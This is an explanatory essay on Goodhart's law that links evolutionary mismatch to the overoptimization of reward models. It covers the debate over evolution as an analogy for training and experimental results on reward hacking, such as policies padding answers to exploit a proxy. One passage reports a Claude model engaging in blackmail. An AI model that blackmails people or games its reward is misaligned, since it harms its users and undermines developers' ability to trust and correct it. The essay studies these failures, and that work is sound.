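Elizabeth, a commenter on *Goodhart Taxonomy*, objected to Garrabrant's use of sugar as an example of extremal Goodhart. She argued that the taste for sugar was an accurate guide to calories and had never been a guide to vitamins, since sugar was rarer than vitamins. She said human ancestors would have benefited from eating Twinkies, which are packaged cream-filled sponge cakes, if they had been able to get them.

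Elizabeth blamed an open-ended liking for something that becomes harmful in excess. She wanted to distinguish proxies that someone can hack from accurate proxies that rest on a wrong model of the world. As a better example of a hackable proxy, she suggested the bright colours of fruit, which indicated vitamins until modern breeders learned to breed for the colour itself.

Garrabrant replied that the Twinkie was why sugar was a good example. The liking for sugar developed when sugar was scarce. People then got better at obtaining it, and at the new high levels the liking was no longer a good guide. Elizabeth didn't think that going beyond the range of past experience should count as Goodhart's law. She kept the term for cases in which the signal or the value stays within its familiar range but the link between them breaks, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without the usual calories.

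To illustrate the difference between these two kinds of break, suppose, with invented numbers, that eating *s* grams of sugar a day has a benefit of *s*(100 − *s*)/25.

| What a person consumes in a day | Sweetness, in grams of sugar | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The most that an ancestor could find | 20 | 64 |
| The ideal amount | 50 | 100 |
| A modern excess | 120 | −96 |
| An artificially sweetened drink | 20 | 0 |

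Up to 20 grams, more sugar is always better, so there is no selection against a stronger liking for it. Excess sugar does harm because the person has eaten more than the most beneficial amount, although sugar still supplies calories as reliably as ever. An artificially sweetened drink is no sweeter than an ancestral diet could be, but it lacks the calories.

Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, make nearly the same distinction as Elizabeth. They write that the inputs to people's evolved psychology may now differ in quantity and intensity, or may no longer have the same association with fitness. They regard both as evolutionary mismatch, so on their account Elizabeth's distinction is between two types of mismatch.

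Garrabrant and Elizabeth also had different true goals in mind. Elizabeth treated sweetness as a proxy for calories, and Garrabrant treated sugar as a proxy for what was good for him, so a sugary drink meets her goal but not his. The disagreement was also partly about the word "Goodhart". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the taxonomy for not making clear what phenomenon the word refers to, and Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of overoptimization presupposes that something is using a metric to optimize.

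In his last reply, Garrabrant agreed that not every difference between the training data and the later environment is a case of Goodhart's law. It is one if the environment differs because someone's optimizing has made the proxy large. In that case, he argued, the optimization causes the proxy to fail, a claim that doesn't depend on what the failure is called.

### Who was searching?

Garrabrant's condition suggests a test for both animals and machines: would the failure have occurred if nothing had been searching for high proxy values? A search here is any process that produces variants and keeps, or makes more of, those that score higher on the proxy. Natural selection and a training algorithm both qualify, because a search doesn't require intent.

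| Case | What searched for high proxy values | Who bears the cost | Would it have happened without the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model eggs | biologists trying out dummies | the gull | No |
| Beer bottles | nothing | male beetles | Yes |
| Cuckoo chicks | natural selection on cuckoos | the birds that raise the chick | No |
| Red plumage | selection among males, driven by females' choices | females, if redder males make worse mates | No |
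| Sugar | eaters, plant breeders and food companies | eaters | Yes, but on a smaller scale |
| Media feeds | ranking software and people competing for views | viewers | Yes, but on a smaller scale |
| Language-model training | the training algorithm | the model's users | Rarely |

The beetles and the insects on solar panels are cases of pure mismatch. In several of the other evolved cases, a party other than the one harmed carried out the search. A cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other species, and selection favours chicks whose appearance or begging calls get them more food from their foster parents. This is much closer to Garrabrant's adversarial effect than to a beetle's mistake. The biologist in the dummy-egg experiments is not competing with the gull, but the dummies exist only because the biologist made them. Experiments with supernormal stimuli are therefore good evidence that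 animals' responses have no sensible upper limit, but poor evidence of how often animals encounter extreme cues in nature.

Cuckoos and plumage make it hard to explain every evolved failure as mismatch, because neither requires people or a sudden change in climate or habitat. Cuckoos could be described as a new environment for their hosts, and this may be right in Lloyd and colleagues' terms, since they allow the environment to include other living things. But that description leaves out why the environment changed as it did, which is that selection favoured cuckoos that were better at exploiting their hosts.

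Sugar falls between the two. If some natural accident had made sugar abundant, people would probably still have eaten too much of it, so Elizabeth is right that the fault lies partly in the liking itself. But sugar became abundant because people grew, refined and sold it to others who liked it. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, extends the point to products that companies engineer to raise dopamine. He argues that the brain's valuation system evolved where resources were limited, and that modern production and marketing remove the limit. Sacco calls this both an evolutionary mismatch and a proxy failure, and the two descriptions are compatible. The mismatch explains why people are vulnerable, and producers' search for things people like explains why so many products exploit the vulnerability.

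In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have applied the idea of evolutionary traps almost entirely to other species, and that those who study people speak of mismatch much more often. They suspect that this habit has discouraged close study of the cues that keep people trapped. For sugar, such a study would have to include the companies that choose how sweet to make food. Garrabrant observes that an adversary can exploit extremal Goodhart because a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all cases. A food company can do this without changing what sweetness indicates in ordinary fruit.

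Language-model training can also be described as a mismatch. The trait T would be the reward model's way of scoring answers, E1 the answers on which developers trained it, and E2 the answers that the policy gives after heavy optimization. The scoring stays the same while the answers change, just as the beetle's mating response stayed the same when bottles appeared. But the reward model's own scores drove the change from E1 to E2, whereas the beetle's attraction to shiny brown objects did not put bottles by the road. The mismatch view is therefore right that the beetle and the policy reach unfamiliar conditions in different ways. It does not show that the response then fails differently, since the beetle and the reward model may both keep favoring a feature after it has stopped indicating a mate or a good answer.

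## The case that evolution resembles the whole of training, not the reward model

A beetle's attraction to shiny brown objects resembles a reward model only if inherited preferences play the role that a reward model plays in training. Some writers on AI risk instead compare natural selection to the whole of an AI system's training, and human desires to whatever the trained system pursues. What evolved failures imply about reward models depends on which comparison is right.

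### Two ways to line up evolution and training

People get their tastes in two stages. Over many generations, natural selection favoured genomes that build reward circuits making sugar, fat and salt pleasant to eat. Then, over one lifetime, a person tries particular foods and learns to want the ones they enjoy, such as ice cream.

AI training can correspond to either evolution or learning within a lifetime. In the evolutionary mapping, natural selection is the training, and a person's desires are its product. In the lifetime mapping, the training happens after birth, as inherited circuits score one person's experiences much as a reward model scores answers, and the person's habits change much as a policy does.

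| In people | Evolutionary mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | the training algorithm | whatever produced the reward model |
| Fitness | the score that training raises | the quality people want |
| Inherited liking for sweetness | part of what the trained system pursues | the reward model |
| Learning within a lifetime | what the system does after training | the policy's training |
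| A taste for ice cream | a want that nobody trained for | a habit that training rewarded |
| The failure | the system pursues something other than its training score | the score favours something people don't want |

When someone eats too much ice cream, the evolutionary mapping puts the fault in the mismatch between what selection favoured, leaving descendants, and what people came to want, which includes dessert. In the lifetime mapping, the person learned just what their reward circuits reinforced, so the fault is in the circuits. Only the lifetime mapping looks like overoptimization. John and colleagues rely on it when they treat the organism as the regulator and sweetness as its proxy.

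AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope defends the lifetime mapping by dividing any learning process into three levels. The top level contains the largely fixed instructions for how learning works, which are the training code in an AI system and the genome in a person. The middle level stores what the system has learned, in a network's weights or in the connections between brain cells. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this learning to the current situation.

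Training an AI system changes the middle level directly. Natural selection acts on the top level and barely affects the middle one, because children do not inherit what their parents learned. Pope allows for exceptions, such as the circuits that regulate the heartbeat, but thinks people learn most of their behaviour, including their values, during their lifetimes.

### The argument from ice cream and sucralose

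Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long used ice cream as an example when arguing from the comparison between evolution and training. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that people evolved to want things like strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, and that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. He was, in effect, treating ice cream as a supernormal stimulus.

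People's ancestors had access to honey and animal fat, which together can provide more sugar and fat than ice cream. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while equal parts of honey (about 82% sugar) and pure animal fat come to 41% sugar and 50% fat. When a reader pointed this out, Yudkowsky conceded the error but thought the correction made the analogy more meaningful. If people simply liked whatever had the most sugar and fat, anyone who understood their evolution could predict their favourite food. But their preferences depend on details such as whether ice cream is cold or melted, which he thought almost impossible to foresee by any simple means.

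The corrected version appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Aliens who had studied human evolution might expect people to love raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. They would not expect ice cream. Nor would they expect people to like sucralose, an artificial sweetener with almost no calories, although the liking for sweetness evolved because sweet foods supplied energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers who know exactly how they trained an AI system will not be able to predict what it will want once it is powerful enough to invent new options for itself. ("Want" here means what the system steers towards, and need not involve feelings.)

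The reasoning behind this conclusion is in their online supplement, on a page about why an AI system might pursue something other than its training target. Suppose developers train an AI system to paint a barn red. The system might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which could produce a red barn during training. These preferences would lead to different behaviour only when the system had other ways to satisfy them. A more capable system has more such ways, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what it would do later.

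Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about people and reproduction. They argue that if people wanted descendants as such, sperm and egg banks would have long queues, but most people show little interest in the chance to have hundreds of offspring. Their online poll asked whether respondents would pay $1 to have a million children born the next year, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49% of more than 1,500 people refused. At $10,000, only 30% accepted.

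They equate the offer with having 21,739 children, by dividing a million by a person's 46 chromosomes. But a parent passes on only 23 chromosomes to each child, so the equivalent is nearer 43,500. Few ancestral humans could have hoped for either number. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, because Yudkowsky's followers are not typical, a "shady superbeing" made the offer, and some people may have accepted out of kindness to the children. The empty waiting rooms are better evidence, and they show that selection for reproduction need not produce a strong desire to reproduce by every available means.

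### A test with bear fat

Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (November 2025) describes a test of the aliens' prediction. The blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat, which seemed safer than raw fat from a carcass, and served it with honey and salt flakes to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers. Galilei gave it 6 or 7 out of 10.

Six guests rated both the bear fat and ice cream in a survey. Three gave ice cream the higher score, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both 10. The scores, which appear in the discussion under a second copy of the post, *And it was surprisingly good*, average 8.5 for each food. This is very weak evidence that people like the two equally, because the guests had chosen to try bear fat, may have enjoyed the novelty, and were comparing a fresh snack with a memory of ice cream.

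Still, some people could stomach the snack, and the aliens would have looked foolish if nobody could. Signore Galilei concludes that the aliens may have known more about people than Yudkowsky allowed, but could not have predicted from that knowledge which foods people make and sell in large quantities. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the mixture is not a popular supermarket treat, and asked why nobody was betting on its commercial success if a third of those who tried it really found it better than ice cream.

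One answer is that bears are hard to farm. A commenter on *And it was surprisingly good* argues that aliens could have worked out most of the rest of the path to ice cream with a little effort, because people were always going to mass-produce food from tame plant-eating animals and sugary plants. Cream also disperses in water and is easier to digest than lumps of pure fat, which make people feel sick if they eat a bowlful. Another commenter replied that ice cream is much easier to explain for someone who already knows about it, and that aliens would have needed an enormous amount of information to predict it.

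A further comment points out that if people really preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because it is cheaper, they would switch to bear fat, as the aliens had predicted, once they became richer and more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares need behaviour to become less predictable as limits fall away. The commenter still expected people with unlimited power over food to end up with something much stranger than either, so the objection counts against the example more than the argument.

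The example combines two predictions, one general and one specific. Someone who knows that selection favoured eating energy-rich food can predict that people will enjoy sweet, fatty things, but can't predict the soft-serve cone. Similarly, with reward models, a developer who knows that people tend to prefer longer answers has reason to expect padding, but can't tell which sentences the policy will use as padding.

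### The replies from lifetime learning

Pope argues that when people come to like ice cream, reinforcement learning is working as it should. A person eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. Anyone who looked at which actions the person's brain had rewarded could predict the habit.

Yudkowsky treats the past as training and the present as deployment, the period after developers release a system. Pope objects that modern people never lived in the past. Their ancestors learned to hunt gazelle because their reward circuits responded to gazelle, and modern people learn to buy ice cream because similar circuits respond to ice cream. These are two separate training runs, and two learners trained in different environments will usually differ more than one learner that moves from the first environment to the second. Pope thinks that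 confusing these two cases makes an AI system's behaviour after training look less predictable than it is.

He argues from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward an AI system for bad actions. He doesn't claim that this is easy, and mentions that developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a related argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and none of what an organism learns in its lifetime, so selection can control motives only coarsely. They compare selection to a program that trains another program. The final behaviour is hard to predict from the outer program's objective, but we can infer little from this about a network that developers train directly.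 They think a child's upbringing is a better guide to direct training. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

The lending example is sound but limited, because the child hears about lending while growing up. A harder test would be a form of finance that the child's teachers never discussed, such as a bank buying a house and selling it in instalments to the occupant at a higher price. Two people with the same upbringing might well disagree about that.

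A commenter on Pope's argument raised a similar difficulty: developers choose the mechanism that gives rewards, not each reward it gives, and once a system meets new situations, the developers are in the same position as evolution. This is certainly true of a reward model, which scores many answers that no person has judged. If it overrates padding, the policy will learn to pad, even though nobody decided to reward that. Pope's reply explains why the learner is not to blame, but it does not address the reward model's mistakes.

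### Two preferences with the same past

Another commenter expressed the rejoinder using two functions, *f* and *g*, that agree on every ancestral food and differ on ice cream, so nothing in the ancestral environment could have distinguished them. Even if the "intended" result was a liking only for nourishing food, selection could shape that liking only through the foods that existed.

Pope answered that a person's evolutionary history is not part of that person's training, which is correct in the lifetime mapping. But the rejoinder also applies to how the reward circuits came about, and therefore to how a reward model comes about. Suppose people compare answers of up to 300 words, and longer ones really are better in that range. Two scoring rules could fit their choices equally well. Rule A gives one point for every 100 words. Rule B does the same up to 300 words, then subtracts a point for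 each further 100.

| Length in words | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 |
| 500 | 5 | 1 |
| 800 | 8 | −2 |

Rules A and B give the same scores, and so the same probabilities, on every pair of answers in the training data. Between a 300-word answer and a 500-word one, however, rule A gives an 88% chance that people will prefer the longer answer, and rule B gives 12%. A million more comparisons of short answers would not help distinguish the rules, but a few hundred that included long answers probably would.

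Developers can collect those comparisons, which is a large practical advantage over selection, since selection could not act on ancestral humans' responses to foods that did not yet exist. But developers have to think of the case first, and a policy that has trained for long enough may produce answers that nobody anticipated.

Networks also favour some of the rules that fit their data over others. In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one critic of the view that almost anything could emerge from training cited evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. On this account, counting all the rules that fit the data exaggerates the danger, and the question is whether the simplest one is the one developers want. It may not be for answer length, because "longer is better" is a simpler rule than "longer is better up to 300 words".

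### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, considers natural selection a weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding would be a better one. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he would expect them to turn out that way, at least within the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might plausibly break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

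Breeding combines parts of both mappings. It works through the genome and leaves each animal to learn for itself, as natural selection does, but a breeder chooses what to select for, looks at the results and can change course, as a developer does. A later reply to the book, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, adds that breeders also control their animals' environments, as developers choose the text a language model learns from.

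A MIRI staff member, who stressed that the view was personal, objected that selection controls only the traits that something is checking. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against a colour obvious to humans. Breeders selected bulldogs and pugs for flat faces and unintentionally gave them breathing problems. The staff member expected worse side effects in AI systems, which begin less constrained than dogs and can vary in many more ways.

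A critic responded that developers have much finer control than breeders, since they can specify the output they want for billions of inputs, while nobody could breed a dog to speak English. Both arguments seem right about reward models. Developers can correct a reward model in far more detail than a breeder can correct a dog, but only where they have noticed a problem, and preference labels don't reveal side effects such as extra length.

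### Whether the argument proves too much, or nothing testable

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he argues that their reasoning would condemn any descendants who differ from people today, with or without AI. Human culture also changes what people want, and selection will keep acting on later generations. If we can infer nothing about later wants from training and selection, then we should expect any large group of changed descendants to kill the smaller groups around it.

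Hanson rejects the premise that past training predicts nothing. He also doubts that all influence over a system comes early, and thinks there might be a long period in which people react to its varying behaviour and reward some of it. One commenter replied by comparing the future to an engine. Most arrangements of iron are not working engines, and random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by a knowledgeable engineer may not. The commenter concedes that deliberate change can preserve what people value, so the dispute becomes how well developers understand the changes they make.

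Barnett and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the theory rules out too little. The book's main chapter on the subject has roughly 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but effectively no experiments on trained networks. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement does list troubling behaviour by real systems, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's Claude models, under the question *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They take this behaviour as evidence of drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all recognizably human. Clara Collier similarly notes in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, that AI systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking.

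Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI systems to repeat the human case. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, they write that the algorithm that trains neural networks will not find the same solutions as natural selection, even in the same environment. This makes the analogy harder to refute by listing differences, but it also limits what the analogy can show. If the two processes find different solutions, the human outcome can show that a gap between what a system was trained for and what it wants is possible, but not how large or likely that gap will be in AI.

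As a forecast about AI systems far more capable than people, the claim may be impossible to test in advance. Researchers can easily test a narrower version by training a network on one range of cases, withholding another, and checking whether the network treats the withheld cases as they hoped. This test doesn't depend on the examples of the aliens or the ice cream, and its result may differ from one network to another.

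### What each mapping implies about reward models

If evolution corresponds to the whole of training, overoptimization has no evolutionary counterpart. In overoptimization, a policy's reward-model score rises while its answers get worse. Selection acts on fitness itself, so there is no separate score that could rise while fitness falls. Human indifference to sperm banks is therefore not evidence that heavy optimization makes a language model's answers worse.

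The evolution analogy is better evidence that a system's high score is not enough to tell us what it pursues. This would be true even if the reward model were perfect. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on this. He writes that training a system to maximize a reward does not generally make it motivated to get reward, and that, past a certain level of capability, systems with a wide range of motives would all do well in training.

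The analogy with evolution also applies to the reward model's own training. Several scoring rules can fit people's comparisons, just as several possible appetites would have suited ancestral foods, so the data alone do not determine how the trained reward model will score an unfamiliar answer.

The lifetime mapping fits overoptimization well but gives much less support to the claim that the outcome is unpredictable. Signore Galilei tested human appetite with a food that people had rarely or never encountered. A developer can similarly test a reward model before training by having it score a padded 3,000-word answer. But no developer can try every possible answer, and training may find a high-scoring one that nobody tried.

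Pope notes that the response of inherited reward circuits to sugar, fat and salt depends on how full a person already is, whereas a typical reward model scores the thousandth padded answer as highly as the first unless its developers change it. Developers, unlike evolution, can also correct a mistaken reward while the learner is still learning, and Christiano thinks they will have to. He doubts that any reward function of the kind used in training would be safe for an arbitrarily capable system to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about approaches in which the reward function gets smarter alongside the system it trains.

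## What happens to true quality as a language model is optimized for reward

Researchers can test Christiano's doubt about hard optimization on a small scale by optimizing a policy against a reward model and measuring the quality of its answers along the way. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and many later experiments follow their design.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it marked the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. On the gold scale, the starting policy averages 0 and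 the standard deviation is 1.

Under both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The curves followed simple formulas once the researchers plotted gold reward *R* against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning:

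$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and can differ between methods and between reward models. In both formulas, α sets how fast gold reward would grow with distance without the β term, which subtracts a loss that grows faster than the distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

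The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It still predicted the gold reward well when they tested it with *n* up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. These values are only illustrative, but they show the shape of the curve.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold reward |
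|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Gold reward peaks at 1.25, when about 1,400 answers are drawn for each request. A developer who drew 60,000 instead would pay over 40 times as much and get slightly worse answers. But the decline is slow, and it would take about 200 billion draws to lose the whole gain. The peak is always at *d* = α/2β, where gold reward is α²/4β, so if a reward model had half the β and the same α, the peak would be twice as high and twice as far from the start.

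Reinforcement learning can do more damage than best-of-*n* because it moves the policy much further. In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while in best-of-*n* it grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, its gold reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats, returns to the starting policy's level of 0 after 55, and then falls below it.

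The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What the two constants may represent

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using Garrabrant's categories. They attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, in which a proxy equals the true goal plus noise. If the true goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 0, the expected gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score:

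$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If noise is the only error in the proxy, gold reward rises with proxy reward but more slowly, so noise of this kind can't explain why gold reward falls after its peak.

They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, again using answer length as the example. A reward model that learned from its training data that longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

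Their measurements fit this interpretation. In reinforcement learning, the same α worked for reward models of every size, while β shrank smoothly as they got bigger, which is what we would expect if bigger models were more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, models of every size did little better than chance. However, Gao and colleagues inferred the two kinds of failure from the shape of the curves and did not produce either one separately.

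Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what developers gain by collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model partway through. Dividing a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds raises the final gold reward by β*d* log *k* compared with a single run. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to a distance of 7.4 ends with a gold reward of 0, while four rounds covering the same distance end with about 5.1. A gain this large is unrealistic, because it assumes that every round has as much room for improvement as the first. Still, the calculation suggests why John and colleagues expect a proxy to stay closer to its goal when something keeps correcting it.

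### KL penalties and rare, enormous errors

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Lambert's lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, explains that this penalty is the main way to limit overoptimization in practice. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold reward at that divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

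A KL penalty protects quality only if a policy has to move far from the starting model to reach answers with badly wrong scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

For instance, suppose that under the starting policy, the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than *t* points is 1 in *t*². It then overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats. The reward model overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points. A policy that gives those answers once in every 100,000 also gains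 at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so its users would notice no improvement.

If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the model would have to move about 5,000 nats to give answers with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time. Any ordinary penalty would prevent that.

In the heavy-tailed case, average reward can therefore grow without limit while quality stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues also prove a result for light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger. If these errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. However, Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates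 long answers makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 strings of random text fragments and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Scores for the chat model's texts were close to normally distributed, but one test on the random strings was ambiguous. A program that searched for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original model and gain only a few hundredths of a point of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, but so far heavy-tailed error remains a theoretical danger for learned reward models. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, measured a decline in true quality directly. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about other sources of reward, such as profits from trading shares,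 where extreme values are known to be common.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

A developer who limits KL divergence still has to choose the limit. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

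$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

In this argument, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2*M* answers, however well a developer uses the data. When *M* is large, the best of 2*M* draws is about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above average, so this limit on the gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M*. Separately, a policy that has moved *K* nats can't gain more than σ√(2*K*), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The smaller of the two limits applies.

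If every answer were relevant to every request, the exact limit on the gain from the data would be σ√(2 log(1 + 2*M*)). With *M* = 600 comparisons the limit is 3.8σ, and with 300,000 it is 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The KL budget should therefore grow in step with log *M*. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M* with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 requests that people had sent to a chatbot comparison site, generated 600 answers to each with a fixed policy, and paired the answers to make up to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, they trained a proxy and found the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached on 128 new requests, with *n* up to 8,192.

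With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The test therefore rules out growth in direct proportion to the data, but barely separates √(log *M*) from log *M*. With noise-free labels, the larger proxies distinguished these two curves somewhat better. The √(log *M*) curve also fitted well when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, although log *M* then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

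These results concern only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues write that performance "can plateau or degrade" once optimization goes too far, but they put no figure on a decline. Their theory alone would predict a plateau. In their proofs, the proxy reward for each answer is exactly its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward and average gold reward are therefore equal, so pushing the proxy higher can't lower the gold reward. A decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment therefore requires a reward model that generalizes incorrectly from its data, for example by extrapolating a trend towards longer answers indefinitely.

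Their experiment also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. They leave both training and comparisons made by people to future work.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. If overoptimization came only from having a separate network to exploit, these methods should avoid it.

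Quality can also fall under direct alignment algorithms, which optimize a language model on preference data without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with three of these methods. Models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Models trained with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

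Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* did about as well as the formula, so the results support the hump more strongly than any particular equation for it. The largest policy, though, showed little or no overoptimization with one of the methods, IPO, which is designed to keep the KL divergence under better control.

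Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization in DPO to answers missing from the data. The policy in effect acts as its own reward model, because the change in an answer's probability serves as its score. Suppose a request has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and the data contain only two judgements. One person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The training objective is satisfied whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy can therefore satisfy it by giving each of them half the time, or by giving each 1% of the time and the third, which nobody judged, 98% of the time. Real data leave far more answers unjudged, and training may shift probability towards them.

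### Model judges and rubrics

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric that lists criteria for each request. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), this has become a standard way to train models on tasks with no checkable answer, such as giving medical advice.

They trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters against a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much scored the policy on requests from a different source. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

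| Policy size (parameters) | Subject | Peak gold score | Average over steps 400–600 | Same average when half the criteria are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

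The last column shows the effect of Yang and colleagues' remedy, which randomly drops some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. The remedy usually reduced the decline but did not stop it. Even with it, the largest policy lost 16 points on science by step 600.

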